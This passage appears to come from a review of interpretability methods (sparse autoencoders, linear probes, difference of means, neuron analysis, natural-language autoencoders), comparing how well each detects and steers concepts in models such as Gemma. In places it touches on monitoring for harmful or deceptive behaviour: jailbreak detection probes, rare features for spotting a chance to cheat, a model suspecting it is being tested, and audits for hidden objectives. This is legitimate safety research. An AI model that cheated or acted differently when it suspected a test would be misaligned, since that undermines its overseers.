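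To test the direction in Gemma, they added it to the activations on one task's tokens and subtracted it on the other's. The chance that Gemma chose the first task was about 99%, compared with about 1% when they reversed the signs. The added vector was 6% as long as a typical activation, far smaller than in the steering experiments with the toxic persona feature. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

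This direction follows what the model favours in its current role, not simply what training rewarded. With no special prompt, the probe scored harmless answers above harmful ones by 4.52. When a prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, the probe scored the harmful answers higher by 1.15, although the model's weights, and so its training, were the same. A probe on a separate text-embedding model, given the same conversations, still scored the harmless answers higher.

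The direction may represent something broader than a preference between tasks, since the probe also separates true statements from false ones. The evidence shows only that the direction is sufficient to influence choices in one model, and the same method had no comparable effect in Qwen. Gilg and colleagues also found other directions, at right angles to this one, that predicted the choices, so removing this direction might leave the choices unchanged.

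SAE features worked less well in a study of gambling. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had models play a slot machine on which they lost an average of 10% of each bet. Llama-3.1-8B went bankrupt in 5% of games when it had to keep the stake it first chose, and in 85% when it could change the stake every round. In this model and Gemma-2-9B, SAE features at the moment of decision predicted risky betting, even after the team controlled for the balance and the round number.

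But the features that predicted the risk did not change the bets. The team also built a direction by subtracting the activations in low-bet rounds from those in high-bet rounds. This direction did change the bets, more clearly in Gemma than in Llama, but it may include a tendency to write larger numbers as well as a preference for risk. The team's investment game could help separate the two, because the model chooses between gambles with different risks. If the direction also makes the model choose riskier gambles when the stake is fixed, a tendency to write larger numbers can't fully explain its effect.

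## Whether simpler methods find the same causes

The gambling study, where a simple difference of averages did what SAE features did not, fits a general argument against SAE features. An explanation of a model should let researchers do something they can't already do with simpler methods. Researchers who know which concept they are looking for don't need SAE features, because a linear probe, a difference of averages or a well-written prompt usually works better.

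This conclusion follows only if people want SAE features for detecting and steering concepts they can already name. It also depends on the most useful method being the one that best explains the model, which is doubtful.

### Usefulness and explanation

Researchers began to judge SAEs by their usefulness because nobody has a list of a model's true features to check them against. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reasoned that if SAEs will one day help detect deception, they should already help with some easier task that people care about. A fair comparison with standard methods on such a task would show whether SAEs are worth more work.

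That is a sensible way to choose research projects but a weaker test of an explanation. A probe that detects harmful requests perfectly shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. After their experiments, Smith and colleagues became unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts.

### Detecting and steering known concepts

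Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran the largest of the early comparisons. They took 500 concepts from the automatic descriptions of SAE features for two Gemma 2 chat models. For each concept, they assembled 144 training texts, half of which expressed it. The simplest method they tried, difference of means, uses the vector

w = (average activation on texts with the concept) − (average activation on texts without it).

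They detected the concept by taking the dot product of w with each token's activation, and steered by adding a multiple of w. The detection test included hard cases where a related word appeared in a different sense.

For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. The team chose the steering strength for each concept on five instructions and scored the method on five others. The table gives averages over two layers in each model.

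| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with low-rank weight changes (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Vector trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

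Much of the SAE's failure at detection came from bad feature descriptions. When Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and picked the feature that best separated the training texts, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAE usually had a suitable feature, but going by the descriptions led to a different one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions lean towards single words and miss more abstract concepts. The improved score is still barely higher than the 0.914 reached by a classifier that only counted words, without looking inside the model.

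Better detection did not improve steering. The features chosen with the training texts steered slightly worse than those chosen by description, and the linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. These results reflect the difference between what activates a feature and what the feature does, which affects the simple methods as much as SAEs.

The steering result also depends on how researchers choose the feature. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used a supervised procedure to select and label SAE features, and came close to LoRA's performance on the same benchmark. That is a large improvement, but the procedure needs labelled examples, and avoiding those is one of the main attractions of SAEs. Someone with enough labelled examples to choose the right feature could train a steering vector directly.

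Prompting was by far the best way to control the models, especially the larger one, where it scored about 1.07. However, it explains very little about their behaviour. Asking a model to flatter the user produces flattery, but doesn't show why the model flatters users who never asked for it.

### Probes under difficult conditions

An SAE adds little to an ordinary probe when there is plenty of clean data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, therefore looked for conditions where SAE features should have an advantage. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page, and ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B. They trained some probes on the whole activation at the last token and others on the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the two classes.

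The team tested whether adding SAE probes to a practitioner's options would improve the final result. They imagined a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and only then runs the final test. This avoids picking the best of many SAE probes after seeing the test results, which would make SAEs look better than they are. In normal conditions, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes would have slightly lowered average performance.

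SAE probes didn't help on average when there were few training examples or when one class was rare. They also didn't help when up to half of the labels were randomly flipped, or when the test texts differed from the training texts. A feature with a clear meaning can still generalise badly. For example, a feature for the phrase "living room" detected it with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the text was translated into French, because the feature didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

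Much of the SAE probes' apparent advantage disappeared when the team compared them with stronger ordinary probes. SAE probes that used each feature's highest activity anywhere in the text beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2% for SAE probes that read only the last token. When the team let the ordinary probes learn which tokens to read, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

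Smith and colleagues found much the same when detecting harmful requests in Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on one set of jailbreaks and tested them on others, and included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous text into capitals. A linear probe on the activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. Probes on single SAE features couldn't fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt, but worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chats closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

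Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstruction left out information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction instead of the original activation lost less than 0.002 in AUROC on familiar prompts but 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. An explanation tested only on familiar prompts could easily miss that information.

After these results, and similar ones from other groups, the DeepMind team made SAE research a lower priority. They still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating strange behaviour. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* similarly distinguishes believing that some future SAE may prove useful from believing that current ones already are.

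Together, the experiments are strong evidence that SAE features are a poor first choice for detecting a concept someone can name and has examples of. They are weaker evidence about what causes the model's behaviour, because a probe can improve its score by using any trace of harmful intent in the activations, including traces that later parts of the model don't use.

### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether an SAE has to learn meaningful features to pass the usual tests. They trained SAEs with about 74,000 features on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, along with three restricted versions. One had its decoder directions fixed at random values, and another had its encoder directions fixed the same way. In the third, the decoder directions could change during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity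 of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The third version almost matched ordinary SAEs. Descriptions of its features predicted where the features fired with an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. Single features detected concepts with an accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained SAE.

The handicapped SAE also matched the trained one on a causal test, scoring 0.73 against 0.72. Researchers copy some feature coefficients from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and the edit succeeds if the model's output then places Paris in Japan but keeps French as its language.

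The third version is less random than it sounds. A decoder direction d can satisfy the rule and still be

d = 0.8u + 0.6v,

where u is its random starting direction and v is any direction at right angles to u, both of length one. Training can therefore give d a cosine of 0.6 with a direction the model really uses. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves room for a great deal of learning. The encoder could also learn freely. When the decoder directions were completely fixed, the score for editing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the share of variance explained in one type of SAE fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

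So training matters, but a fixed random decoder still did better than most people would expect. One reason is that the editing test uses a second round of training to choose which coefficients to copy. With tens of thousands of directions to choose from, this second round can combine features that mean little individually into a useful edit. Many experiments on behaviour and preference also choose a few features from a large SAE because they work, and usually compare them with random features from the same SAE. A stricter control would repeat the whole search in an SAE with random parts and check whether the best features found there work just as well.

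Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were much more common than others, as in real models. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The artificial problem is probably harder than the real one in one respect, because it has about 20 active features per 100 dimensions, compared with at most 14 in the Gemma SAEs.

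The bias towards common features is a serious problem for anyone looking for rare behaviour. Omitting a feature that fires only when a model detects a chance to cheat adds little to the average reconstruction error, so an SAE can leave it out and still score well. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and do not reject SAEs altogether.

### Looking for causes nobody has named

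The best reply to the negative results is that they test SAEs on the wrong task. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, separates tasks that take a concept as input from tasks that produce one as output. *AxBench* and the probing studies test the first kind, in which researchers start with a concept and look for a matching direction. Explaining why raters prefer certain answers is the second kind, since the researcher starts with the answers and hopes to find the concept.

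A linear probe is less helpful there. A probe trained to separate chosen from rejected answers gives a single direction that mixes length, tone, accuracy and everything else that predicts the label, whereas an SAE gives a list of features that people can read and test one by one. A reward model's penalty for links and the rejection of off-topic advice about sustainability are findings of this kind.

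Simpler methods can find some of the things that SAEs find. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a punctuation feature separated human from AI-written texts in one dataset, and found that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it also responded most strongly to punctuation. Smith and colleagues discovered through SAE features that only their harmless examples contained questions. They doubted that they would have noticed this with linear probes alone, but thought other methods might have revealed it with more time. They fixed such faults before comparing the SAE with the linear probe, so the probe benefited from what the SAE had found.

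Kantamneni and colleagues also found one case where a feature had an advantage that matters for preference data. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a feature for ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels, and the labels were often wrong. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, the vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the sentences with wrong labels, this feature was more accurate than either a probe on 128 features or an ordinary probe. The SAE had never seen the labels, so it couldn't learn their mistakes. But the feature's accuracy over all the sentences was about the same as the other methods', so it must have done worse on some of the correctly labelled ones.

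These examples show that SAEs can suggest causes, but not that they suggest more than a simpler method would. The most obvious alternative is a language model that reads the answers and proposes what separates them. Researchers could test this by planting several causes in a preference dataset, for example by swapping the labels on pairs where one answer mentions a particular subject. They would give one group of investigators an SAE, another a language model, and a third an ordinary probe with the texts that most activate it, all with the same amount of time and compute. If the SAE group found planted causes that the others missed, without reporting many false ones, that would be good evidence that SAEs can find causes that simpler methods miss. The most informative causes to plant would be rare ones and ones that are hard to put into words.

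### Back to neurons

The newest rivals also try to discover causes without naming them first. One approach goes back to individual neurons.

Arora and colleagues used gradient-based attribution to trace circuits through feed-forward neurons, and found them as sparse as circuits built from SAE features. Marks and colleagues had found that neuron circuits were less sparse for subject–verb agreement, but they used a tiny model, and neurons may become more specialised in larger ones.

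Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, makes that argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026. It counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata says neurons become confusing mostly by growing outwards from one concept. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

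Cammarata also reinterprets a famous image-model neuron that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. It seems to detect a V shape found in both. In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata estimates that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, while a 2023 estimate put the share of interpretable neurons at 1.7%. Mowshowitz warns that the two estimates aren't directly comparable, so part of the rise reflects a change of standard. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) separately found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

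Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, is less impressed. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still look like mixtures of meanings. He also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might have a harmless meaning on its own but contribute to a dangerous plan when it fires with a neuron for socks.

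If Cammarata is broadly right, finding causes becomes simpler in some ways. The output of a feed-forward block is exactly the sum of its neurons' activations multiplied by their output weights, plus an offset. Researchers who ablate neurons there therefore have no reconstruction error, and no second dictionary that might give a different answer. In a reward model, the dot product of a neuron's output weights with the reward direction w would show how much that neuron directly adds to the score. Attention blocks would still need their own explanation.

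Researchers can test every neuron without choosing candidates first. *Neuron Persona Library* describes an experiment that pushed each of a model's 442,368 neurons up and then down, and asked the model each time who it was. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI.

This search for directions that can change a persona is impressive, but it has the same weakness as steering with SAE features. If a neuron has "one main job", we can clearly describe when it fires, which is the easiest of the five claims to establish. Cammarata's percentages don't show how many of these neurons have equally clear effects.

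### Descriptions instead of features

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that SAEs and attribution graphs produce complicated results that only experts can interpret. Its alternative uses two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other rebuilds the activation from that description. Reinforcement learning trains them together to make the rebuilt activation as accurate as possible. An investigator can then read a description of each activation instead of looking up dozens of features and their labels.

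Anthropic used this method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It also compared the method with other tools in an audit where the investigators couldn't see the training data. That is a better test of a tool than the earlier audit for a hidden objective, where all the successful teams had access to the training data. Success in an audit like this shows that the descriptions lead investigators to the right hypothesis, even if some statements in them are false.

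Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that either. Suppose a description reads "the user is asking about tax, and the model suspects a test". If the second model can rebuild the activation almost as well from the first half alone, training does little to make the second half correct. An investigator could rebuild the activation with and without the second half and take the difference as a vector for the supposed suspicion, then remove that vector from the real activation while the model runs. If the model's behaviour didn't change, or changed just as much when the same procedure was applied to an irrelevant phrase, the description would have failed as a causal explanation.

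Researchers might find possible causes of human preferences sooner with neurons or written descriptions than with an SAE, but they would still have to test those causes by showing people rewritten answers.
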